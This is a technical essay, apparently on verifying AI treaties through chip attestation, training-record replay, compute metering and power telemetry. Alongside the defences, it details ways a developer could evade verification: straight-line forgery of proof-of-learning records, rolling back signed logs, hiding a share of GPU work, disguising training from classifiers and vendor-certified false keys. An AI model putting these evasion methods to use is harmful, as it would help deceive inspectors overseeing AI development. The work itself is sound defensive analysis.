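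If reviewers with the source code found nearly all the violations and those without it found few, a treaty would have to give inspectors access to the source, and developers would have to decide whether they could accept that. If both groups missed many, attestation could still show that thousands of machines were running the same software, but not that the software obeyed the rule. Recomputing sampled outputs would then be better evidence of which model ran.

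## Can attestation vouch for the record of a training run?

A verifier can recompute one of a model's outputs in seconds, but the record of the model's training covers months of work on thousands of chips. The verifier can't tell from the finished weights which data went into them or how much computing they took. The prover therefore has to supply a record of the training, and the verifier has to check whether it is genuine. Researchers first tried to do this by re-running parts of the training. Trusted hardware could reduce how much the verifier has to re-run if the hardware's signatures are sound.

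### Snapshots, transcripts and inspections

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a way to detect large training runs that break an agreed rule, such as a limit on compute or a ban on certain data.

1. Governments monitor the small number of factories that can make advanced AI chips, and keep a directory of who owns each chip.

2. While a chip is working, its firmware interrupts it at random moments and hashes the part of the model's weights that the chip holds in memory. The firmware stores this hash on the chip, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. The prover keeps the weights themselves.

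3. The prover also keeps a training transcript for each run. This consists of the training data in the order of use, the settings, and copies of the weights saved along the way, called checkpoints. The verifier receives only hashes of it.

4. Inspectors pick chips at random from the directory. They check each chip's serial number, look for tampering and collect the stored hashes.

5. For every hash, the prover must produce a transcript that leads to those weights. The two sides test the transcript on a "trusted cluster", a group of chips with no connection to the outside, so that the verifier never sees the raw data. The same cluster then checks whether the training obeyed the rule.

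The snapshots have to come at random moments because the prover could otherwise swap in harmless weights just before each one.

Inspectors need to examine only a sample of the chips. If 1% of the prover's chips took part in a hidden run, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one of them. To reveal the run, a sampled chip must also have taken a snapshot during it. If chips take one every ten days on average, a chip that worked on the run for 30 days has a 95% chance (1 − e^−3) of holding at least one. This lowers the overall chance of finding a snapshot from the run to 94%.

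Large runs are much easier to catch than small ones because they occupy a larger share of the chips. For a prover with 100,000 H100s, Shavit estimated that a 90% chance of catching a run the size of GPT-3's would take 24,300 inspections a year. A run 400 times larger would take only 60 inspections. Shavit also estimated that if the world had 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a run of about 10^25 operations anywhere would take about 232,000 inspections a year, enough to occupy some 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

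These figures apply to runs that use at least twice the permitted compute. A snapshot taken before a run reached the limit is not evidence of a violation, since the prover could have stopped training there.

The calculation also assumes that the logs on the sampled chips are true, or that inspectors will notice if they aren't. Shavit did not rely on attestation for this, because the prover has unlimited physical access to its chips. Instead, Shavit expected most hardware attacks to leave damage that an inspector could see. The cheap attacks on memory published since then make this less certain, because at least one of them leaves no trace. They target host processors, which Shavit would let manage the logging where an AI chip lacks the necessary security features. If the prover could hide the evidence on nine out of ten of the chips involved, the 300 inspections would have only a 26% chance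 of catching the prover (1 − 0.999^300). If it could hide the evidence on all of them, more inspections would not help.

### Why a replay never matches exactly

Even if the snapshot is true, the verifier has to check the transcript the prover offers to explain it. Replaying the whole run would take as much computing as the original training. A government that did this for every run would need as much computing as all AI developers combined.

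In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues had already suggested replaying only parts of a run, so that developers could prove they had trained a model that somebody else claimed to own. The developer saves a checkpoint every so many steps and records which data it used in between. The verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones.

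The two sets of weights will differ slightly even if the developer is honest. Computers round their results, and a GPU may add the same numbers in a different order each time. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts from the left, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100. Adding the second 0.4 gives 100.4 again, so the answer is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Training involves a huge number of such sums, and each step starts from the result of the last one, so the differences grow.

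Jia and colleagues measured this growth on a small image-recognition model, using a scale on which 1 is the distance between two models trained separately from different starting weights. Repeating a single step gave an error of about 0.001. Repeating the entire run of 78,000 steps, with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order, gave an error of 0.955, so the copy was almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would be. Software settings that remove some of the randomness cut this to 0.569, but they slowed training and made the model less accurate.

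The verifier therefore has to replay short segments and accept any result that falls within a set tolerance of the saved weights.

### How the tolerance lets in a false history

*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) showed that faking such a record could take almost no computing. A year earlier, Jia and colleagues, most of whom also worked on this paper, had believed it would take at least as much as training the model. In the attack, the attacker has a finished model but no record of its training. The attacker picks random starting weights, draws a straight line from them to the finished weights, and marks so many false checkpoints along the line that the gaps between them are much smaller than the tolerance. Finally, the attacker claims to have used a learning rate (the setting that controls how far each step moves the weights) close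 to zero.

For example, a model might have one weight that starts at 0 and ends at 10, and the verifier might have a tolerance of 0.01. The attacker declares 2,000 segments, each of which moves the weight by 0.005. To check one of them, the verifier loads the checkpoint at 4.000 and trains with the declared learning rate, which hardly changes the weight, so it ends at 4.000. The attacker's next checkpoint is 4.005, which is within the tolerance, so the segment passes. All the other segments pass in the same way, although no training took place.

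The attack worked on real image-recognition models, even against a verifier that replayed every segment of the training run. The attacker could also declare any data as the training data. In AI verification, a prover might use the same attack to claim that it trained a model on harmless data when it had used banned data.

Another attack exploited a shortcut meant to save verifiers effort. Jia and colleagues had advised verifiers to check only the largest weight changes, because they expected forged records to contain sudden jumps. Fang and colleagues did five pieces of genuine training in each pass through the data, with a learning rate high enough to make the resulting weight changes the largest, and invented the rest of the record. The verifier replayed only the genuine parts and accepted the whole record.

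A verifier can defend against this by choosing segments at random after the prover has handed over its hashes. Fang and colleagues also found that making the tolerance proportional to the size of the change blocks the straight-line attack. In the example, the verifier's replay barely moved the weight, so the tolerance would be close to zero and the forgery would fail. This stopped every attack known at the time, but Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody could prove such a scheme secure without a better theory of how neural networks learn. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still described the original method as vulnerable to false proofs that take little computation to produce.

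### Tying the history to the data

A prover in AI verification is a more dangerous opponent than someone who has stolen a model. It knows the true training history, so it can alter that history instead of inventing one, and it might be willing to spend more on the false history than it spent on the training. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents a set of tests designed for this opponent, called proof-of-training-data.

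The prover first has to give up control over the starting weights and the order of the data. It calculates

seed = H( H(d1), H(d2), …, H(dn), r )

where d1 to dn are the items of training data and r is a short random number. A public random-number generator turns the seed into the starting weights and the order in which the model sees the data. If the prover later changes a single item, it gets a different seed, and with it different starting weights and a different order. To pass off an innocent dataset as the real one, it would have to find a dataset whose seed happened to fit the checkpoints it already had. Choi and colleagues think this is practically impossible, though they have not proved it.

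They also found a test for whether each segment involved real training. Just after a model has trained on a piece of text, it predicts that text slightly better than similar text it has never seen, and this advantage then fades. The verifier can therefore check whether the advantage appears at the checkpoint where the prover's record implies it should. Testing 1% of the data this way takes about 1.3% as much computing as the training did.

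Choi and colleagues tried this on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and on published models with up to a billion weights. The effect was clearer in the larger models but weaker towards the end of training. The test detected false checkpoints on a straight line and a record that joined the beginning of one run to the end of another. It could also identify segments where the prover had skipped some of the declared data.

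The test can't find undeclared data because the verifier doesn't know which text to try, but replaying a segment can reveal it. In the GPT-2 experiments, a replay showed a clear difference when the researchers had secretly added 50% more text of the same kind to a segment, or 5% more in the form of computer code.

To detect added data, the verifier still has to replay a segment that contains it. Suppose a record has 1,000 segments and the verifier replays ten of them at random. If the prover added data to 300 segments, the verifier has a 97% chance (1 − 0.7^10) of replaying at least one of them. If the prover added data to only one, the chance is 1%, unless an unusually large change in the weights shows the verifier which segment to replay. Choi and colleagues accept that their tests would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. This could be enough to plant a back door in the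 model.

The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task. The seed depends on the training data, and in reinforcement learning most of that data doesn't exist until training is under way. This gap is serious because developers now use reinforcement learning heavily in their most capable models.

### What a signature at the source adds

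In both schemes, the verifier starts with a record that the prover wrote. A TEE could instead sign the record as the training happens. After each segment, an attested program would hash the data, the settings and the weights from the start and end of the segment, and the chip would sign the result.

The verifier can check the signed hashes without allowing any tolerance, because the program hashes the weights that the machine actually produced and nobody has to reproduce them. Each segment must start from exactly the weights the previous one ended with. A prover can't insert invented checkpoints without signatures for them, and any extra data would show up in the record whether or not the verifier suspected it. Reinforcement learning is also easier to cover, since the program can hash the data as the model generates it. If the verifier trusted the signatures, it would need to replay only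 a few segments, mainly to confirm that the approved software worked as its reviewers thought.

The Graphcore accelerator that Vaswani and colleagues described comes fairly close to vouching for the record of a training run, because its attested program files also cover reading the data and writing the finished weights. The prototype ran training tasks up to 17 times as fast as a CPU system using AMD's TEE. Several organisations could contribute data to one run, but each had to be honest about what it supplied. In AI verification, attestation can likewise show which file the program read, but somebody still has to open the file to check whether its contents match its label.

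On current NVIDIA hardware, the best guide to the overhead is the 13% slowdown that Asad and Grunseid measured on one server, although they did not produce a signed record of the run. Hashing the checkpoints should add little. At two bytes per weight, their 41-billion-parameter model takes up 82 gigabytes, which a processor could hash in 41 seconds at two gigabytes a second. The program would also have to hash the optimiser's state (running averages that training uses to adjust each step), which can be larger than the weights, but it would need to hash both only once per segment.

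A TEE could also protect the replay, which might remove the need for a trusted cluster. If the verifier's replay program ran inside a CVM, the prover could supply its data and weights without revealing them. But the CVM would have to run on a machine to which the prover had never had unsupervised access. Otherwise a prover with a stolen attestation key could sign a false replay as easily as a false record.

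Choi and colleagues suggest a different way to reduce how much training the verifier must replay. The verifier picks a segment, and the prover repeats it on its own machines while saving checkpoints closer together. The verifier then picks one of the shorter segments between these checkpoints, and the process repeats. If the first segment has 1,000 steps and the prover divides it into ten each time, two rounds leave only ten steps, which the verifier can run itself, though it would still need hardware similar to the prover's.

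### When the signed record is wrong

The signatures could fail in several ways, and replay would reveal only some of them.

| What goes wrong | What the prover gains | Would replay reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The prover has the attestation key | It can sign entries for training that never happened or that used other data | Yes, if the verifier picks an affected segment and the difference exceeds the tolerance |
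| A voltage fault corrupts a check, such as whether the data is on an approved list | A genuine signature on a false entry | Yes, on the same conditions |
| A segment is missing from the middle of a run | It hides the data used in that segment | Yes, and the hashes on either side of the gap already disagree |
| The prover rolls back the log | It erases entries for work it has already done | No |
| A whole run is missing | It hides a model | No |

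Replay still works if the prover has the attestation key, but attestation then no longer reduces the number of segments the verifier needs to replay.

A prover can hide training by rolling back the log, without forging any entries. Suppose that each entry includes a hash of the one before, so that nobody can change an old entry without invalidating all the later ones. The prover copies the log after entry 400. It then trains on banned data, which the TEE records in entries 401 to 500, and saves the resulting weights elsewhere. It then restores the old copy of the log and starts again from entry 401 with permitted work. Every signature is genuine and every entry follows from the last. Any segment that the verifier replays will match, because the prover did everything that is still in the log. Encrypting the log doesn't prevent this, since the old copy will still decrypt correctly.

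To prevent it, something the prover can't reset has to track the log's latest entry. This could be a hardware counter that only goes up, as long as the program writes the count into each entry. In one version of Shavit's design, the chip can't resume work until the verifier's server confirms that it has received the latest hash. If the TEE sent the newest hash of the log to such a server every hour, a second version of entry 401 would contradict the first, and the prover could erase at most an hour of work. On 20,000 GPUs that each perform 10^15 operations a second, an hour of work is 7.2 × 10^22 operations, less than 1% of 10^25. A prover that did this repeatedly would have to explain what its chips were doing in the missing hours.

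The prover might also roll back the firmware. A chip maker may have signed earlier versions that didn't log anything, and the prover could reinstall one of these for the length of a forbidden run. Shavit's design therefore needs chips that refuse old firmware. Shavit points out that a prover might also delay installing the logging firmware until just before an inspection, so the chip may have to attest to the update well before the inspection.

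### Proofs that need no trusted chip

Zero-knowledge proofs offer a way to check training without relying on a chip's key or a numerical tolerance. In such a proof, the prover shows that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data that went into it. In principle, the prover could show that a dataset and a program with specified hashes produced weights with a specified hash. Even an attacker with full physical access to the data centre couldn't forge the proof.

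The obstacle to cryptographic proof of training is the amount of computing it requires. In 2023, Choi and colleagues called such methods impractically slow for training, and Shavit ruled them out for the largest models. Three years later, Ansari still placed them among the least mature of the mechanisms that a treaty would need most. If proving a training step took 1,000 times as much computing as the step itself, proving one segment in every thousand would take as much computing as the whole training run. By comparison, confidential mode added 13% overhead in the test on one server, and the statistical tests for proof-of-training-data added 1.3%.

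A zero-knowledge proof would also leave some of the same gaps. It would show where one set of weights came from, but not whether the prover had trained another model as well. For the next few years, the realistic options for large models are signed records, replay, or a mix of the two.

### What would settle the question

Researchers first need to measure how much honest replays differ at a realistic scale. Most of the evidence comes from image-recognition models and from language models with at most a billion parameters. Researchers could replay the same training segments of a model with tens of billions of parameters on several kinds of chip and record how far the results spread. They could then add increasing amounts of banned data to a segment until the resulting difference exceeded this spread. If a model could learn a dangerous skill from too little data to detect this way, replay could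 not enforce a ban on that data, and the verifier would depend on the signatures.

A blind trial could then compare signed records with replay. Several developers would train models in TEEs on a few hundred GPUs, using reinforcement learning for at least one model. A second team would secretly tamper with half the runs. This team would have a working attestation key for some of the machines, and could add data to a single segment or roll back a log. The verifiers would see all the records and have enough compute to replay 1% of each run.

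If they identified nearly all the altered runs and rarely accused an honest developer, a treaty could use signed training records even before vendors had solved the problem of physical attacks. If they caught only the alterations made without the key, the records would be no more trustworthy than the hardware that signed them, and a verifier would have to replay much more of the training run or wait for better chips. Frequent false accusations would be just as damaging, because governments would soon learn to ignore accusations.

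## Can attestation account for everything a chip did?

Replay can expose a false entry in a training record, but it can't find a run that the prover left out. To find one, a verifier has to compare the total work the chips did with the work the prover declared. Attestation reports don't supply that total. Each report covers one CVM or one GPU, so a prover can hand over thousands of genuine reports while some of its chips do undeclared work.

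### How much work 1% can hide

Because a GPU in confidential mode belongs to a single CVM, a prover that wants to hide GPU work has to use other GPUs or other times. With 10,000 GPUs, it could run the declared service on 9,900 and a forbidden training run on the other 100. It could instead stop the service on every GPU for 15 minutes a day, restart the GPUs outside confidential mode and use that time for training. It could also exaggerate how long a job took, declaring 100 hours instead of 99. Gloria Z suggests recomputing randomly chosen workloads to catch such exaggeration.

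For Gloria Z's example data centre, with 1% of the work hidden, the full sum is

total rate = 10,000 × 10^15 = 10^19 operations a second

hidden rate = 1% of 10^19 = 10^17 operations a second

time to reach 10^24 operations = 10^24 / 10^17 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days

This assumes that the hidden GPUs always work at full speed. In practice, they spend some time waiting for data and for each other. If they averaged 40% of full speed, an illustrative figure, the run would take 289 days.

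The same calculation gives the accuracy a verifier needs. To rule out a hidden run reaching 10^24 operations within a year, the verifier must show that the undeclared share is below 0.32% if the chips could run at full speed, or below 0.8% if they could run at only 40% of that speed. For a data centre with 100,000 GPUs, both limits are ten times smaller.

The number of operations also depends on the kind of arithmetic. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) cites NVIDIA's figures for the A100, which give 19.5 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit ones. A verifier that knew only how long the chip was busy could misjudge the number of operations by a factor of 32.

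### Counting operations on the chip

The H100 already has performance counters for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, power and traffic over its links. Ansari considers adapting them the cheapest form of metering but also the weakest, because engineers designed the counters for debugging. The prover's own software reads and reports the values, so it can change them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that the software could also replay old readings from a permitted job while the chip does something else.

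O'Gara and colleagues describe signed meters, whose readings a prover could change only by tampering with the meter or stealing the signing key. A running total that nobody could reset would also help the verifier detect undeclared work. Suppose a chip's total rises from 500 to 590 units between two reports and the prover has declared 80 units of work. The verifier then knows that 10 units are undeclared, even if the prover sent no readings in between. A register of chips would reveal any chip that never reported.

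Another design would stop the chip when its licensed usage runs out. Ansari describes a proposal by Petrie to spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling a circuit the chip can't work without. Each block holds a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip works. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its circuit until it receives a new signed licence. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use less than 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors.

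With these blocks, the verifier wouldn't need the prover's readings. If it had licensed 100 units of work and confirmed declarations for 97, the prover could have hidden at most three. The prover would also have no signing key to steal, because checking a licence requires only the verifier's public key. Instead, it would have to physically alter the blocks. There would be thousands of them, but no sealed enclosure would protect them.

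Neither signed meters nor licensing blocks are available on AI chips today. Ansari cites Barnett and colleagues' assessment that on-chip mechanisms lack working prototypes, and Aarne and colleagues' estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely.

A licensing scheme can also leave unlicensed chips with some computing power. In one RAND proposal that Ansari cites, a GPU with an expired licence slows to 1% of its normal performance instead of stopping. At that speed, 10,000 unlicensed GPUs would together perform 10^17 operations a second, as much as the hidden share in Gloria Z's example.

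A chip could also refuse to run any software it hasn't attested. Gloria Z suggests that if every chip in a data centre had to attest to approved code, the site's declarations might be complete. Today's GPUs don't enforce this, since the owner can switch confidential mode off. If they did, the prover could run unapproved code only by exploiting a flaw in the start-up checks or in the approved code. The vendor could still weaken the rule for everyone by signing new firmware.

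### Counters that give away secrets

Counters precise enough to check a declaration can also reveal what a protected program is doing. In *CounterSEVeillance* (2025), Gast, Weissteiner and colleagues found that the host could observe 228 kinds of event, such as instructions completed and branches taken, while a CVM ran on an AMD processor. They interrupted the CVM after each instruction to read the counters.

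Suppose a program handles its secret key one bit at a time, using 10 instructions for a 0 and 15 for a 1. An attacker who counts 15, 10, 10 and 15 instructions knows the bits are 1001. The researchers used a similar method to follow the branches in a real cryptographic library. On a fully patched system, they recovered all ten of the 4,096-bit RSA keys they tried, each from a single signature in under eight minutes.

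AMD had treated the counters as harmless because they were supposed to reveal only which code was running, and code is usually not secret. After the researchers reported the attack, AMD planned to add protection. A prover could use the attack to steal the key that signs its log, so a counter meant to reveal undeclared work could help the prover sign false records of the work it declares.

According to *TEEcorrelate*, by Weissteiner, Rauscher and colleagues, Intel's TDX already hides a CVM's activity from the host's performance counters, and AMD plans to do the same. This protects the CVM but prevents the host from measuring how much work the CVM does. TU Graz, where several of the researchers work, points out that cloud companies rely on these counters to monitor their systems. A verifier would also lose a possible source of totals for the CVM's work.

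Weissteiner and colleagues propose a compromise. The processor would update the host's counters only after the CVM had completed a large batch of instructions, perhaps a million, and would shift each value by a random amount of up to 1,024. In a count of a billion instructions, that shift is an error of about one part in a million, far smaller than the 0.32% that matters in the 10,000-GPU example. They calculate that attacks which took between half a second and about seven minutes would take between one day and more than two years. They expect almost no loss of speed, but this is only an estimate because the design needs new hardware.

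The proposal covers CPUs, but the same conflict arises on GPUs because NVIDIA's confidential mode disables detailed profiling. A signed hourly total of the GPU's operations would be enough to check completeness without detailed profiles, and an attacker could learn very little from it about any single instruction.

### Reading the power supply

A verifier can also measure the electricity that chips use. According to Ansari, the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, an average of 150 kilowatts. A meter for the whole building could reveal a run of that size but couldn't distinguish it from a climate simulation.

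A hidden 1% would also be hard to find with such a meter. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* notes that NVIDIA's documentation gives an accuracy of plus or minus 5% for the power readings of two much older generations of GPU, and no figure for the A100's energy counter. In a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, 5% of the electricity could power 500 of them. Random errors would mostly cancel out over so many chips, but a calibration error shared by all of them would not.

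Researchers have therefore tried to recognise training by the pattern of the readings. During inference, the chip only calculates the model's output. During training, it also works backwards through the model to find how each weight should change, which takes about twice as many operations as calculating the output, and then updates the weights. Software called a workload classifier can learn these differences from labelled examples. Ansari cites classifiers that used data such as power, network traffic and processor use to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but the operators who supplied that data weren't trying to hide anything.

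In 2024, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* listed deliberate evasion as an unsolved problem for classifiers. Three studies from 2026 have tested such evasion.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that NVIDIA's GPUs already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari alternately devised better disguises and trained a better classifier, producing 20 families of disguise. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and tried four disguises on 17 models. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) also used a current probe, but Kimpson trained his software only on declared work, without examples of cheating, and it flagged everything else. He tested it on five disguises.

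| Test | Who controls the readings | Overall result | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier classifiers cited by Ansari | Operator | 95% accuracy | Not tested |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Operator, unless the hardware prevents tampering | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% accuracy in the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Verifier | 97% accuracy | At least 99% detected for three disguises; 48–88% for the fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
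| Kimpson | Verifier | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | At least 99.9% of time windows flagged |

These results are better than Scher and Thiergart expected in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Disguises also slow the prover down. The disguises Gargiulo and Kulp tested cut training speed by 28% to 69%, and a 69% cut would stretch the 116-day run to more than a year.

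False alarms are a bigger problem in a large data centre than on a test bench. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of the work that was not training. If 100 of 10,000 GPUs were secretly training and the rest were doing permitted inference, the classifier would flag about 99 of the training GPUs and about 303 of the others. If the prover used a disguise that the classifier caught only 43% of the time, it would flag about 43 training GPUs and the same 303 others.

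Repeating the test would help only if it wrongly flagged different GPUs from day to day. If one kind of permitted work always resembled training, the test would flag the same GPUs every time, and the verifier would have to recompute some of their work.

If Kimpson's single false alarm reflects the true rate, 10,000 GPUs would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. That figure could be several times higher or lower, because one alarm is far too few to establish a rate.

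Gargiulo and Kulp's current probe responds only to changes in current, so it can help identify the kind of work a GPU is doing but can't measure the total energy used. The verifier would need a second instrument to measure that. It would also need access to every GPU it wanted to monitor and probably a continuous presence on site.

It is still unclear how well any of these methods would work in a full-size cluster. Rahman and Tajdari's largest machine had eight GPUs, and Gargiulo and Kulp used one GPU. Classifiers that separate training from inference also can't distinguish a permitted model from a forbidden one. Reinforcement learning may be especially hard to classify, because much of it consists of a model generating text, as in inference.

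### Checking the network and the memory

Verifiers could make some undeclared training impractical by limiting how much data the chips can exchange. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to the outside. A connection of one megabyte a second could carry 250,000 tokens of text a second, at four bytes per token, but would take almost 23 hours to carry one set of updates for a model with 41 billion weights, at two bytes per weight. An ordinary training run exchanges updates at every step.

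This limit wouldn't prevent training inside a single group. At 10^15 operations a second each, 128 chips could reach 10^24 operations in about 90 days, so a treaty with that threshold would need smaller groups or extra checks. Training methods that exchange less data also weaken the limit over time. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds. O'Gara and colleagues add that a few compromised devices could carry combined updates between groups meant to be separate.

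The verifier can also check what a GPU holds in memory. If the prover declares that a GPU is running model M, the verifier can demand a quick calculation that uses M's weights. Gloria Z suggests that a GPU which had to load the weights first would answer too late. For example, if M takes up 70 of a GPU's 80 gigabytes, the prover would have to remove M to fit a large hidden model, and reloading M at 10 gigabytes a second would take seven seconds. The calculation would have to use a large part of M, since the prover could load a small part almost at once.

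The verifier would issue these challenges at random times. If a GPU spent 1% of its time on a different model and received a challenge every ten minutes, a day of challenges would have a 76% chance (1 − 0.99^144) of catching it. But the prover could keep M in memory and use the remaining space for a small hidden job, or use M itself for undeclared work. The challenge shows what the GPU has in memory, so the verifier would need another measurement to find out how hard the GPU was working.

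Gloria Z presents this as an idea that still needs evaluation. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores similar measurements for cases where the verifier trusts neither the host nor the GPU. It reports statistical signs of GPU activity that don't depend on trusted firmware or the vendor's counters, and presents them as a supplement to other forms of accountability.

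### Setting a limit when one signal may be false

Several imperfect checks can limit the undeclared share of a chip's work even if the prover has defeated one of them. Suppose on-chip meters show that at most 0.1% of the work is undeclared, power readings show at most 2%, and memory challenges show at most 3%. If the verifier trusts all three, the limit is 0.1%. If it thinks any one of them, but only one, might be wrong, it can still rely on the 2% limit, because the power readings must be right if the meters are wrong. If two might be wrong, only the 3% limit remains.

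The verifier needs to know how many checks could fail together, but not which check is false. Checks that rely on the same signing key count as one check. Power and network classifiers might also share a weakness, if the same disguise makes both classify training as inference. None of the three 2026 studies measured how often different kinds of check fail together.

In this example, the verifier would need to improve both the power readings and the meters. A 2% limit is about six times too loose for the 10^24 threshold in a 10,000-GPU data centre, no matter how accurate the meters appear.

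None of these limits covers chips the verifier doesn't know about. Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips from the factory would be more reliable than searching for secret data centres, although Ansari notes that infrared images can reveal some undeclared sites by their heat.

A good account of the chips' time also makes other kinds of cheating harder. Baker and colleagues point out that a prover faking a declared workload might then have no more compute for the fake than the real workload would have used. This would rule out some compute-intensive ways to invent a training history.

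### What would settle the question

The most useful experiment would measure the smallest share of computing capacity that an owner could use for undeclared work and a verifier could still reliably detect. About 1,000 GPUs could run ordinary commercial work for three months while a team acting as the owner hid other work on them, starting with 5% of capacity and gradually reducing it to 0.1%. The team could falsify any one of the verifier's signals. Each week, the verifiers would state an upper limit on the hidden share, and the organisers would record how often the true share exceeded it. They would also count the false alarms and the hours staff spent investigating them.

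Negotiators could use the result to choose a threshold they can enforce. In a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, reliably limiting hidden computation to 0.3% of capacity would rule out hidden runs of more than about 10^24 operations a year. A 5% limit would allow a hidden run of 1.6 × 10^25 operations in a year, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

On-chip meters need a separate test, but someone has to build a meter before it can be tested. NVIDIA could begin by publishing which counters keep running in confidential mode and adding a signed running total of the GPU's work to its attestation report. An independent team with physical access would then try to lower the total or make the GPU work without increasing it. Even if the team failed, most of the world's AI chips would lack the meter for years, and a verifier would have to monitor those chips from outside.

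## Who holds the keys, and how much tampering must be prevented?

A meter on the chip, like every other source of attestation evidence, would have to sign its readings with a key. The verifier would trust that key because a company such as Intel, AMD or NVIDIA had certified it. The verifier has no further check on the company, so if the company certifies a false key, the prover can forge reports without attacking a chip.

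### How to forge a report without a chip

With the vendor's help, a prover could forge a report that a server ran model M when no such server exists. The prover generates a pair of keys on a laptop, keeps the secret one and sends the public one to the vendor. The vendor signs a certificate stating that the key belongs to a genuine chip. The prover then writes a report with the approved measurement, the latest firmware version and the verifier's nonce, and signs it with the secret key. The report passes all of the verifier's checks. A register of chips would expose an invented serial number, but the vendor could use the number of a real chip that the prover keeps in a storeroom.

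Gloria Z calls the origin of these keys the hardest part of TEE hardware to accept, and thinks vendor collusion is not far-fetched when national security or trillions of dollars are at stake. The essay cites no documented case of such collusion or of the theft of a vendor's certifying key. That is only weak evidence that neither has happened, since those involved would try to keep it secret.

Someone who stole a vendor's certifying key could impersonate any chip the vendor might have made. To recover, the vendor would have to revoke every certificate signed with that key, including those of honest owners, and verifiers would not know which of the old reports were false. The nearest published example is the TEE.fail attack, but the Intel key it exposed could certify attestation keys for only one machine.

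A government could also put pressure on a vendor. Governments have sought back doors before, as with the Clipper chip, and they control vendors' access to markets. Gomes describes an August 2025 arrangement, which he calls legally contested, that let NVIDIA and AMD sell certain chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. That arrangement is very different from a secret order to certify a false key, but a rival state would find it hard to rule out such an order.

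The danger depends on whether the vendor is based in the country being verified or the country doing the verifying. If an American vendor certifies the chips in an American data centre, a Chinese verifier has to worry about false reports. If the same vendor's chips are in a Chinese data centre, the American verifier has less reason to doubt the reports, but China has to worry about a back door that leaks its secrets. The vendor could also revoke the certificates of uncompromised chips in China during a dispute. If the chips were Chinese-made, each country would face the other's risks.

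### Sharing out the trust

One proposed remedy is to derive the key from the chip's physical irregularities, using a physically unclonable function. For example, when a chip powers on, each of its memory cells settles at 0 or 1. The pattern is nearly the same each time on one chip but differs between chips because of microscopic variations. The chip corrects the small differences between readings and turns the pattern into a secret key. The factory never has to create the key or store it in fuses, so the vendor has no copy to lose or misuse.

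But somebody still has to certify that a particular public key came from a real chip, and the vendor could falsely certify a key generated on a laptop. So the verifier would have to collect the public key directly from each chip before the prover received the chip. Petrie and Aarne also point out that the chip has to reconstruct the secret key whenever it uses the key, and an attacker with fine probes or a laser might then read it from the chip's internal wires.

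Another remedy is to have several certifiers. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring the factory could publish its own table of the chips' public keys, so outsiders can compare the tables. Gomes proposes regional authorities under bodies such as the African Union, ASEAN and Mercosur.

Suppose each of three certifiers has an independent 5% chance of being corrupt or losing its key. If a chip needs approval from all three, the chance that a false key could be approved is about 0.01% (0.05³), but any one certifier can block a legitimate chip. If two approvals are enough, no single certifier can block a chip, but the chance that a false key could be approved rises to about 0.7%. These figures hold only if each certifier examines the chips for itself. Three certifiers that copied the vendor's list would be no better than one. Certification also doesn't help once a prover has extracted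 the key from a properly certified chip.

Open designs address a different worry, that the vendor has hidden a back door in the chip's root of trust, the component that holds the keys and checks the first software to run. OpenTitan and Caliptra are two such designs, and Petrie and colleagues recommend extending one of them for AI verification. Gloria Z notes that some open designs are already in commercial products such as Chromebooks.

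Publishing a chip's design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. Petrie and Aarne suggest scanning randomly chosen chips and comparing the scans with the published design. If the factory had put a back door into the master pattern it uses to print the circuit, every chip would contain it, and one good scan might be enough to find it. If the factory had altered only a small batch, inspectors would have to scan many chips, and detailed scans can destroy them. Another option is to use chips whose logic the buyer configures after manufacture, which would make it harder for the factory to know where to put a back door.

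### A processor that watches the accelerator

FlexHEG combines an open design with physical protection. A sealed enclosure holds each AI chip, or small group of chips, together with its memory and a separate guarantee processor. In the version that Petrie and Aarne favour for robust guarantees, data and instructions can reach the AI chip only through a component called an interlock, which the guarantee processor monitors.

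In the model M example, the server would send M's weights and program through the interlock, and the guarantee processor would hash them on the way in. While the AI chip worked, the guarantee processor would recompute a small sample of the results. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving it enough processing power to check one of the 192 main computing units on an NVIDIA Blackwell chip, or about 0.5% of the work. The guarantee processor would also encrypt any data that left the enclosure and give the decryption key only to approved devices, so the guarantee processors could identify which chips were working together. Finally, it would sign a statement that M had produced Y.

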